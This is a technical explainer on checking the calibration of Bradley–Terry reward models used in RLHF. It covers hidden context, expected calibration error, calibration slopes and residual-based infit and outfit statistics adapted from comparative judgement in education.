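# Subgroup calibration and residual checks of Bradley–Terry reward models

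## Bradley–Terry reward models and the context they leave out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a language model. They usually link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other.

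*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and researchers have since used it to rate sports teams, wines, universities, typefaces and school work.

Unlike a bare score, a probability can be checked against how often people make the predicted choice. If a reward model assigns a probability of 0.73 to each of a large number of comparisons, people should choose the predicted response in about 73% of them. Statisticians call this property calibration. One can check it on all comparisons at once, or separately for each annotator, kind of prompt and period. The pooled and separate checks can disagree, partly because of which information the reward model receives and which it doesn't.

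### How people's choices become training data

A comparison starts with a prompt and two responses, usually both generated by language models. An annotator reads the responses side by side and picks one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common interface with a five-point scale, which runs from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no tie. Developers typically reduce the answer to a binary choice before training, so a strong preference and a slight one count the same. The "chosen" response is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

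Comparisons are also collected at different times, and instructions and goals shift during the work. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems.

Developers do not always keep or publish a record of who made each choice, and without one nobody can check a reward model annotator by annotator. Nvidia required three to five independent annotators for every comparison in its open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected far more information about the people making the judgments for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models between 22 November and 22 December 2023. Participants used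 a slider to rate up to four responses to their opening prompt, and anyone can turn these ratings into pairwise choices by taking the higher-rated response in each pair. The team linked each rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile, partly because existing datasets tend to carry little information about annotators.

A comparison record contains the prompt, the two responses and the choice, and may also include an annotator identifier and a date. A standard reward model learns to predict the choice from the prompt and the responses. It does not use the identifier or the date, even when they are recorded.

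### The formula, the loss and the training of a language model

Take two responses to the same prompt, A and B. The margin, m, is the score of A minus the score of B. The Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator chooses A is the logistic function of the margin:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the margin is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the probability that A is preferred to B is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 3 gives 0.95, and a margin of −1 gives 0.27. The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a margin of 1 means the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A.

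The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability as 1.5 and 0.5, namely 0.73, so a score of 1.5 means nothing on its own. Adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the probabilities unchanged, as long as annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Multiplying the scores by a constant scales the margins and so changes every probability except 0.5.

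Margins also add up along a chain. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 that A is preferred to C. Hamilton and colleagues explain that this rule about odds is enough to derive the whole model. It also rules out circular preferences, where people mostly choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Training fits the reward model's probabilities to the recorded choices by minimising the average log loss over all comparisons. If the model gives A probability p, the loss is −log p when the annotator chose A and −log(1 − p) when the annotator chose B. At p = 0.73, the loss is 0.31 if A is chosen and 1.31 if B is chosen, so a confident wrong prediction raises the loss more than a confident right one lowers it. If 100 people judged the same pair and 73 chose A, the average loss for that pair would be lowest at exactly p = 0.73, regardless of which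 73 people chose A.

In practice, 100 people almost never judge the same pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models met in 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model on average. In a reward model's training data, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the model has to score it from its text, using what it has learned from similar responses. This sparsity also limits later checks. A single choice is recorded as 1 or 0, so testing a prediction of 0.73 requires a group of comparisons.

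*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes in detail how OpenAI applied the procedure to InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model, removed its last layer and trained it to output one number instead of text. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together solved the problem. The researchers then shifted the scores so that example answers written by the contractors averaged zero. They could do this because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss.

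In the last stage, the language model generates a response, the reward model scores it instead of a person, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to raise the score. OpenAI subtracted from this score a penalty that grew as the language model moved away from its starting point. The size of the margins matters here as well as their sign, because doubling every score shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as halving the penalty.

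### Hidden context

Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula from one set of assumptions about annotators. They assume that every response has a single true value, and that each annotator perceives this value with some bias and chooses the response that looks better. They also assume that the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution, which is the same for every annotator and every pair.

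The same formula also follows from assuming that each act of judgment is random. A probability of 0.73 could mean that 73 people in 100 would always choose A, or that each of 100 people would choose A on 73 occasions out of 100. The assumptions exclude an annotator who leans the same way throughout, for example by favouring short answers wherever they appear. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, allows for such people by giving each annotator their own unobserved reward function. If annotators do differ in this way, a single score has to average over them somehow. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral human preference, and the resulting score depends on whom the developers sampled, how they modelled the labels and which loss they used.

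Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave the name "hidden context" to anything that affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model. They write the value of a response a as u(a, z), where z is a hidden variable. The reward model only has data averaged over z. In those data, the rate at which A beats B is the share of cases in which z makes A the better response, with ties counting as half.

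Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. The company asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and prefer other content, while the remaining 20% are low-income students who badly need the information. Income is not an input to the reward model. The other content wins 80% of the time in the pooled data, so a reward model that fits the data gives it a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Reinforcement learning then teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain a little, but the low-income students lose information that matters a great deal to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that reward models of this type implicitly rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule based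 on how often each response beats the others.

Income is one of many unobserved variables, which also include the day of the week and the month of the year. Hidden context can also come from mixing objectives. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators judged about half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was more harmless. A reward model trained on the combined data receives no indication of which criterion applied. Annotators also differ in their tastes and values, and the data usually don't identify who made each comparison.

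Siththaranjan and colleagues also count noise as hidden context, which makes the concept very broad. On this view, a person who misjudges a response one afternoon has acted on a hidden variable. Such noise can be large. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small. Leaving ties aside, that is the rate one would expect if each person picked their usual favourite 80% of the time on each occasion, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability in the admissions example is also 0.8, although nobody in it wavers, so the same probability can arise with or without noise.

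Nearly every preference dataset contains hidden context under a definition this broad, so finding some is unsurprising. It is much more useful to know whether that context is something stable that a developer could record and act on, such as the annotator or the criterion, or only ordinary inconsistency in human judgment.

### Pair accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. For InstructGPT, OpenAI divided its contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports an accuracy of 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for those in the group left out.

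These figures are close to the rate at which the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another, which was 72.6%. The reward model therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice would have. Disagreement between contractors limits how accurate any reward model can be. If one response in every pair had a 0.73 probability of being preferred, even a perfect reward model would predict the choice correctly only 73% of the time.

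Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so a correct prediction with a margin of 0.01 counts as much as one with a margin of 5. Multiplying every score by ten would leave accuracy unchanged but raise the probability of 0.73 in the earlier example to 0.99995. Sun and colleagues argue that this need not matter, because a reward model's purpose is to identify the better response, and any scores that preserve the right order will do that. The argument is fair when the developer only wants to pick the best of several candidate responses, but weaker for reinforcement learning with a penalty, where the size of the scores affects how far the language model moves. It also depends on there being one right order, and the admissions example has two.

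Hidden context can lower a reward model's accuracy. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on parts of HH-RLHF and tested how well each predicted judgments of helpfulness. The model trained only on helpfulness comparisons reached 72.6% accuracy, while the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons reached 68.2%. A developer who saw only the second figure could easily blame noisy annotators, because accuracy alone doesn't identify the cause.

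High accuracy on a benchmark is also a poor guide to the quality of the language model that a reward model helps to produce. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this a "proxy gap". *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found in its experiments that accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the performance of the resulting language models, while accuracy on prompts like those used in training was considerably more informative.

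Suppose a reward model assigns a probability of 0.8 to its predicted response in each of 1,000 comparisons, and annotators choose that response in 800 of them. The model's accuracy is 80%, and its probabilities match the pooled choices exactly. This could happen because every annotator goes against their usual preference one time in five, or because four-fifths of the choices come from people who always prefer the predicted response and the rest from people who never do. Accuracy and the pooled match are the same in both cases, but sorting the choices by annotator would distinguish them, given enough choices from each. The remaining questions are what else comparing predicted and observed choices by group can reveal that accuracy cannot, and when such a comparison justifies concluding that hidden context shaped the choices.

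## What it means for preference probabilities to be calibrated

Before comparing predictions with choices, one has to fix which response in each pair the probability refers to. Call one response the first and the other the second. Let Y be 1 if the annotator chose the first and 0 if the annotator chose the second, and let p be the probability that the reward model gives the first. The model is calibrated if, for every value α that p takes, annotators choose the first response in a share α of the comparisons:

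P(Y = 1 | p = α) = α

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, define calibration for rankings of any length, and for pairs their definition gives the same condition. They also give an example of a model that meets this condition for every pair of items but has the wrong probabilities for rankings of three.

Researchers also use "calibration" for several other things. Thies and colleagues note that one line of RLHF research concerns the confidence a language model expresses in its own answers, such as a chatbot's claim to be 90% sure. *CHARM* (2025) uses the word for adjusting a reward model with scores from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, to reduce its bias toward particular language models' responses. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a response's "calibrated reward" as the share of a base model's responses to the same prompt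 that it beats, counting ties as half. This share depends only on how the responses rank, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged, unlike a Bradley–Terry probability.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups comparisons that the model did not see in training into bins by predicted probability. For each bin, it plots the share of comparisons in which annotators chose the first response against the average prediction. The points for a calibrated model lie close to the diagonal.

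The table gives an invented example with 1,000 comparisons. The first response in each pair is the favoured one (the one with the higher score), so no prediction is below 0.5.

| Predicted probability | Comparisons | Average prediction | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 250 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
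| 0.8–0.9 | 150 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

This model is overconfident. Where it predicts the choice with 95% probability, annotators agree only 81% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of comparisons in bin b, N is the total, o_b is the observed share and p_b is the average prediction. For the table, the ECE is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.084. The formula uses absolute gaps, so an underconfident model could have the same ECE as this overconfident one, and only the diagram would show which is which.

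Anthropic published an early plot of this kind for preference data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It shows the reward models' accuracy against the margin m instead of the probability, and compares it with the curve 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, so people made the predicted choice a little more often than the margins implied. Anthropic concluded that the scores could be trusted as probabilities, at least on data like the training set.

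*RewardUQ* (2026) reported ECEs below 0.1 for reward models built on two sizes of the language model Qwen3. The smaller models gave more probabilities near 0.5 and tended to be slightly overconfident in their more extreme ones. The errors are low partly because the researchers capped validation ECE at 0.05 when choosing training settings.

### Storage order and the favoured response

Preference datasets usually store each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. If an analyst always puts the chosen response first, every outcome is 1 and the calibration check fails even for a perfect model.

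A model that gives one response in every pair a probability of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated if annotators choose that response 80% of the time. But if the pairs are scored in storage order, with the chosen response always first, that response has a probability of 0.8 in 80% of pairs and 0.2 in the other 20%. The observed share is 100% in both bins, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes this problem and notes that zero error would then require a perfect predictor with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

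The mistake is easy to make because the usual training loss subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score. For a similar reason, the dataset in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always puts the preferred item second, so every label is 1 and the paper's reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range.

One remedy is to shuffle the order within each pair. Shen and colleagues instead enter every pair twice, once in each order, with an outcome of 1 for one copy and 0 for the other. An analyst can also put the response the model favours first in each pair, as in the table, so that Y records whether the model ranked the pair correctly. According to Shen and colleagues, this gives the same overall ECE as entering both orders.

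Including each pair in both orders makes the calibration plot symmetric about its centre. *RewardUQ* interprets a line flatter than the diagonal as overconfidence and an S-shaped curve as underconfidence. The second copy of each pair adds no information, so any standard error should still use the original number of pairs.

All of these orientations hide position bias. If annotators tend to pick whichever response appears on the left, shuffling or reversing the pairs averages that tendency out. To detect it, an analyst has to treat the left response as the first in each pair, which requires a record of the display order.

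### The calibration slope

In the table, the observed shares are about what one would expect if every margin were twice as large as it should be. A calibration slope measures this kind of error. It is the coefficient b in a logistic regression of the choices on the margins:

P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bm))

The fitted slope b is the value that makes the observed choices most probable. A slope of 1 means the margins need no rescaling, below 1 means the model is overconfident, and above 1 means it is underconfident. If every comparison in the table had its bin's average prediction, the slope would be about 0.49, with a standard error of 0.06. A prediction of 0.95 corresponds to a margin of 2.94. Multiplying that margin by 0.49 lowers the probability to 0.81, which matches the observed share.

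This regression has no intercept, so its slope does not depend on which response is listed first. Swapping the two responses turns m into −m and Y into 1 − Y, and these changes cancel out in the fit. The slope is therefore correct even if the responses are left in the order they were stored. With an intercept, the changes no longer cancel. If every outcome is 1, the fit keeps improving as the intercept grows, so the regression has no finite solution.

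*WildReward* (2026) fitted a slope and an intercept on half of its test data, then measured the ECE on the other half. It reported 2.76% for its own reward model and 8.81% for an earlier one, ArmoRM. Because the fit rescales the margins before the ECE is measured, a reward model with margins ten times too large could do just as well on this test. The 2.76% therefore doesn't establish that the raw margins give correct probabilities.

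A slope can only stretch or shrink the margins. Histogram binning is more flexible because it replaces every prediction in a bin with the preference rate observed in that bin. It can correct a calibration curve of any shape but needs enough comparisons in every bin. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applied histogram binning to open-source reward models because their raw probabilities might be overconfident, and used half of the dataset to fit the bins.

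### Accuracy and calibration can move separately

If a calibrated model scores one response 1 point above another, it gives that response a 0.73 probability of being preferred. Doubling every score raises the probability to 0.88, but annotators still choose the response 73% of the time. The calibration slope falls from 1 to 0.5, while accuracy is unchanged. The model in the table ranks 616 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, and would still do so if a developer halved its scores to correct its overconfidence.

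Temperature scaling, a common correction in machine learning, divides a model's raw outputs by a constant fitted on separate data. For a reward model, this amounts to multiplying the margins by a slope. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tried it on Gemma-2-9B, a language model they used to judge other models' responses. The ECE fell from 0.1285 to 0.0827, while agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.74%. The labels came from Google's Gemini, prompted with randomly chosen personas, so the result concerns simulated annotators.

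Noisier training labels can improve calibration. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in the preference dataset UltraFeedback before training, the ECE on examples from the benchmark RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086, and the reward models kept at least 93% of their accuracy on UltraFeedback's own evaluation set. This is partly because the model learns probabilities closer to 0.5, which offsets overconfidence, but still favours the same response. For example, if annotators choose a response with probability 0.95, flipping 30% of the labels lowers the rate in the data to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68.

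If the pairs are in random order, a model that gives 0.5 to every pair is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between responses. Real reward models with better calibration tend to be more accurate, though Thies and colleagues found that the correlation on RewardBench 2 was imperfect.

### What the probability should match

When several people judge the same pair, a prediction could be compared with the next choice of a random annotator, the majority label, or the share of annotators who prefer the response. These targets can differ. Suppose a random annotator's next choice is A with probability 0.8. The majority label is then A, but the share who prefer A could be 80%, if annotators disagree and each always picks the response they prefer, or 100%, if they all prefer A but pick B by mistake one time in five.

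Li and colleagues' target is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a given response. This suits a reward model trained on individual choices, because its expected log loss is lowest when it predicts that probability. The target depends on the pool of annotators, so a model can be calibrated for one pool and miscalibrated for another. Developers who care more about the share of people holding each view can train an ensemble of reward models to match that share. Thies and colleagues also mention this approach.

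When a developer merges several annotators' votes into one majority label before training, the reward model learns to predict the majority's choice, and its probabilities become more extreme. If three annotators each independently choose A with probability 0.8, the majority chooses A with probability 0.90. With five annotators, that probability rises to 0.94. A reward model that learned 0.94 from such labels would be calibrated for the majority of five but overconfident about an individual annotator's choice.

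Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the majority label is the wrong standard wherever people disagree. They imagine an oracle, a classifier whose probability for each label equals the share of people who would give it. The oracle's most probable label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is below 100% on every item that divides people. ECE counts this gap as miscalibration, which the oracle could reduce only by overstating how much people agree.

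Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human judgments per item about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03 and left its accuracy at 74%, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Earlier annotators had disagreed on the items in ChaosNLI, so the oracle's error would be smaller on an ordinary dataset, but the standard would still be flawed.

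They propose three measures that compare a model with the full set of human judgments:

- Human Distribution Calibration Error is the total variation distance between the predicted and human shares. For a pair of responses, it is simply |p − s|, where s is the share of people who chose the first.
- Human Entropy Calibration Error is the difference in entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. On a pair, it would be zero for a model that predicts 0.8 when the human share is 0.2.
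- Human Ranking Calibration Score is the proportion of items on which the model and the annotators put the labels in the same order. On pairs, this reduces to agreement with the majority.

Only the distribution measure captures both the direction and the strength of a preference, so it is the most useful of the three for pairwise data. But it needs many votes per item, because with a single vote the observed share is 0 or 1, and even a correct prediction of 0.8 would differ from that share by 0.32 on average. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that most datasets have too few annotations for their measures.

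Their objection doesn't apply to a check against individual choices. Among comparisons where the oracle predicts 0.8, 80% of individual choices go to the predicted response, so its ECE is zero apart from sampling error. One vote per pair is enough for this check if there are many pairs. However, the check tests only the average over comparisons with similar predictions, whereas Baan and colleagues want the probability to be right for every item.

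### Small samples

Sampling error makes even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. ECE is never negative, so chance deviations in either direction raise it, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains that the estimate is therefore too high on average for such a model. In a bin of n comparisons with a true probability of p, the observed frequency differs from p by about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on average. If predictions are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.10 with 100 comparisons, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

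For the 1,000 comparisons in the table, the same formula gives an ECE of about 0.02 from chance alone, so an ECE of 0.084 is clear evidence of miscalibration. With 100 comparisons in the same proportions, chance alone would give about 0.07, so 0.084 would be unremarkable. Many individual annotators contribute 100 comparisons or fewer.

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. If an analyst enters every pair in both orders and puts everything in a single bin, the average prediction and the observed share are both exactly 0.5, so the ECE is zero for any model. Even with the best number of bins, the bias shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, according to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons.

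*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. The method fits a correction to the model's predictions on one part of the data and measures how much the correction reduces a suitably chosen loss on the rest. A correction that only fits noise does not reduce the loss on new data, so on average the estimate is no higher than the true calibration error.

The calibration slope is more reliable than ECE in small samples because it is a single estimate that can fall above or below 1. It can miss errors that don't scale the margins by a constant factor, such as overconfidence at small margins and underconfidence at large ones, but it is much more sensitive than ECE to errors that do. With 100 comparisons distributed as in the table, its standard error would be about 0.18, so a slope of 0.49 would be almost three standard errors below 1.

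## Residuals of paired comparisons and the misfit of a judge

A residual describes a single comparison, whereas the calibration slope and ECE describe a whole set. An analyst can therefore sum residuals over any group, such as one annotator's choices or all the prompts about medicine. Researchers in educational assessment have done this since at least the 1990s. In comparative judgement, a method of marking schoolwork, judges repeatedly decide which of two pieces of student work is better, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their decisions into a score for each piece. Residuals help identify judges whose decisions are inconsistent with everyone else's.

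### Raw and standardized residuals

The raw residual is Y − p, the observed choice minus its predicted probability. Suppose a model gives the first response a probability of 0.9. The residual is 0.1 if the annotator chooses that response and −0.9 if they choose the other. If the prediction is right, positive residuals outnumber negative ones nine to one, so the average is zero.

The variance of a residual is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.9. Dividing the residual by its standard deviation gives the standardized residual, also known as the Pearson residual:

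z = (Y − p) / √(p(1 − p))

At p = 0.9, z is 0.33 for the expected choice and −3 for the unexpected one. At p = 0.6, the two values are 0.82 and −1.22.

Bramley (2007), in *Paired comparison methods*, reviews studies in which examiners compared exam scripts from different British exam boards to check that the boards were grading to the same standard. Most of these studies reported the share of judgements with a standardized residual beyond ±2, which was usually at or below the 5% they used as the benchmark for chance. That benchmark comes from the normal distribution, but a single choice has only two possible outcomes, so the share depends heavily on how evenly matched the pairs are. The standardized residual goes beyond ±2 only when the judge makes a choice to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. If every favourite has a probability of 0.7, a perfectly calibrated model produces no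 such residuals, and if every favourite has a probability of 0.9, it produces them in 10% of judgements.

### The group statistic Z

A sum of residuals is more informative than a count of extreme ones. The statistic Z divides the sum for a group of comparisons by the standard deviation that the sum would have if the predictions were right:

Z = Σ(Y − p) / √(Σ p(1 − p))

For a calibrated model, Z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a group of 100 comparisons, its distribution is usually close to normal, so values beyond ±2 occur about 5% of the time.

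Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each judge 100 pairs, with the response the model scores higher listed first. In each of Ana's pairs, the first response has a predicted probability of 0.6 of being chosen, and she chooses it in 60 pairs. Her residuals add up to 60 − 60 = 0, so Z is 0. In each of Ben's pairs, the predicted probability is 0.9, and he chooses the first response in 70 pairs. His residuals add up to 70 − 90 = −20, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.09) = 3, and Z is about −6.7.

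The model's probabilities are right for Ana but badly wrong for Ben, whose choices have a calibration slope of only 0.39. The model is still more accurate for Ben, at 70% against 60% for Ana, but he judged pairs that should have been much easier to predict. Ranking annotators by accuracy would therefore give the misleading impression that the model works better for Ben.

Z measures the strength of the evidence for an error, so an error of the same size gives a Z further from zero when there are more comparisons. If the model predicts that annotators will choose the favourite with probability 0.6 and they choose it 58% of the time, Z is −0.4 with 100 comparisons and −4.1 with 10,000. The mean residual is −0.02 in both cases and is the better measure of how large the error is.

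The calculation assumes that the model did not train on these choices and that the choices are independent given the predictions. Pairs from a single ranking, as in InstructGPT's data, are not independent, and treating them as independent can make Z look more significant than it is.

### Choosing a sign for the residuals

Swapping the two responses in a pair turns Y into 1 − Y and p into 1 − p, so the residual keeps its size but changes sign. The order of the responses in each pair therefore determines what a sum of residuals can detect.

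A random order detects nothing. Let the model give response A the probability p, and let an annotator choose A with probability q. If A comes first, the expected residual is q − p. If B comes first, the annotator chooses the first response with probability 1 − q while the model predicts 1 − p, so the expected residual is (1 − q) − (1 − p) = p − q. When a coin toss decides the order, the expected residual is

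½(q − p) + ½(p − q) = 0

This holds for every p and q, so the mean residual of any group is zero in expectation, even if its members always choose against the model. Across repeated shuffles of Ben's pairs, Z would average zero, with a standard deviation of 1.7. An analyst who shuffles the pairs to avoid the storage-order problem and then averages residuals by annotator will find no consistent error for anyone.

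To find an error, the analyst has to order the two responses in each pair by something that might be related to the error. Putting the response with the higher reward first, as in the example of Ana and Ben, tests whether a group prefers that response as often as the model predicts. A negative sum of residuals means that the model is overconfident for that group, and a positive sum means that it is underconfident.

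The residuals test for position bias if the response on the left of the screen is listed first in each pair. The proof above doesn't apply here, even if the interface assigned the sides at random, because the annotator saw the layout before choosing and may have responded to it. Suppose an annotator chose the left response in 62 of 100 pairs, and the model's probabilities for the left responses add up to 50. If the variance is 24, as it was for Ana, Z is about 2.4. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, mention a simpler check, the proportion of "left" and "right" decisions each judge makes. The residuals improve on this by accounting for which responses were on the left. The software described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* can also estimate an order effect as part of the model.

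An analyst can use any recorded feature of the responses in the same way. For example, listing the longer response first tests whether a group chooses longer responses more often than the model predicts. Suppose the favourite was the longer response in 50 of Ana's 100 pairs and the shorter response in the other 50, and Ana chose the favourite 40 times in the first set and 20 times in the second. The total is still 60, so Z with the favourites first is still 0. With the longer response first, the model predicts that Ana will choose the longer response 30 times in the first set and 20 times in the second, but Ana chose it 40 and 30 times. The residuals now add up to 20, and Z is about 4.1.

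The residuals measure only preferences beyond what the reward model's scores include, and those scores may already favour length. A positive sum therefore does not necessarily mean that a judge likes long responses. The method also cannot detect a preference for a feature that nobody measured.

The feature can also depend on who is judging. Examiners might favour work from their own exam board, and Bramley suggests looking for this in the residuals of comparisons that involve that board's scripts. Most studies avoided the problem by never showing judges scripts from their own board. Two studies that allowed such comparisons checked for this and found no significant bias.

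### Outfit and infit

Squaring a residual removes its sign, so a statistic based on squares has the same value whichever response comes first. Two such statistics come from Rasch measurement, a family of models for educational and psychological tests. In the basic Rasch model, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is the logistic function of the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Replacing ability and difficulty with the scores of two competing items gives the Bradley–Terry model.

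The outfit mean square is the plain average of the squared standardized residuals. The infit mean square weights each of them by p(1 − p), which simplifies to a ratio of two sums:

Outfit = (1/n) Σ z²

Infit = Σ(Y − p)² / Σ p(1 − p)

Infit and outfit both have an expected value of about 1 when the model is right. In *Computation of OUTFIT and INFIT Statistics*, Wright and Masters (1990) interpret a value of 1.2 as 20% more noise than the model allows for, and a value below 1 as a sign that the observations are too predictable. Ana's values are both 1, and Ben's are both 2.78. The two statistics agree here only because each annotator's pairs all have the same predicted probability.

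Outfit and infit can differ greatly when the probabilities vary. For example, a judge's first 99 comparisons might each have a favourite with probability 0.6 and fit the model perfectly. In the last comparison, the favourite has probability 0.99 and the judge accidentally clicks the wrong response. The squared standardized residual for that click is 99, which raises outfit from 1 to 1.98. Infit rises only to 1.04, because its weight p(1 − p) is tiny for that pair. Infit is therefore usually used to assess human judges, who occasionally make slips.

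For a choice between two responses, infit also has a simpler interpretation. Since Y can only be 0 or 1, a little algebra gives (Y − p)² = p(1 − p) − (2p − 1)(Y − p), and therefore

Infit = 1 − Σ(2p − 1)(Y − p) / Σ p(1 − p)

With the favourite listed first, 2p − 1 is never negative. Infit is above 1 when a judge sides with the favourites less often than predicted, and below 1 when the judge sides with them more often. Pairs with more confident predictions get more weight. Infit therefore tests for overconfidence and is closely related to the calibration slope. A judge with firm and consistent tastes that differ from the model's predictions will have a high infit, even though a high infit is often read as a sign of erratic judging.

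Ana's preference for longer responses has no effect on infit, because the extra choices in one half of the pairs cancel the missing ones in the other. A pair with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum of (2p − 1)(Y − p), so a model that gave every pair 0.5 would have an infit of exactly 1 for every judge, whatever they chose. Bramley cites a 1978 finding that random data can fit the Rasch model quite well, and recommends checking separately whether the scores are spread widely enough, relative to their errors, to form a real scale.

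### How comparative judgement calculates infit for each judge

Schools that use comparative judgement upload students' work to a website, where teachers compare it in pairs. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes the usual arrangement on No More Marking, the largest platform. A school that submits 100 pieces of work makes 1,000 comparisons, so each piece appears in 20 of them.

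The software then fits a Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each piece of work. In the basic version, it chooses the scores so that each piece's number of wins equals the sum of its predicted probabilities of winning. A piece that won every comparison would need an infinite score, so No More Marking's software pulls the most extreme results slightly inwards.

Once the scores are fixed, the software calculates a residual for every decision. Jones and Davies give an example in which one student's work has a score of 1.65 and another's has −0.72. The difference is 2.37, which gives the first student's work a 0.91 probability of winning. A judge who prefers it has a residual of 0.09, and one who prefers the other student's work has a residual of 0.91. Both are positive because Jones and Davies always subtract the probability of the judge's choice from 1, which is equivalent to listing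 the winner first. The sign doesn't affect a statistic based on squared residuals, but a plain sum of these residuals would be positive for every judge.

Hamilton and Tawn trace No More Marking's analysis to sirt, a package for the statistical language R. The code in its source file *btm_fit_statistics.R* groups the squared standardized residuals by judge, averages them to get outfit, and weights them by their variances to get infit. It counts a tie as half a win. It also calculates how often each judge agreed with the majority, using only pairs with at least three judgements and a clear majority.

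A judge misfits by ranking the work differently from other judges or by choosing less consistently than they do. Severity alone does not cause misfit because, as Bramley explains, a severe judge perceives both pieces in a pair as worse by the same amount, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

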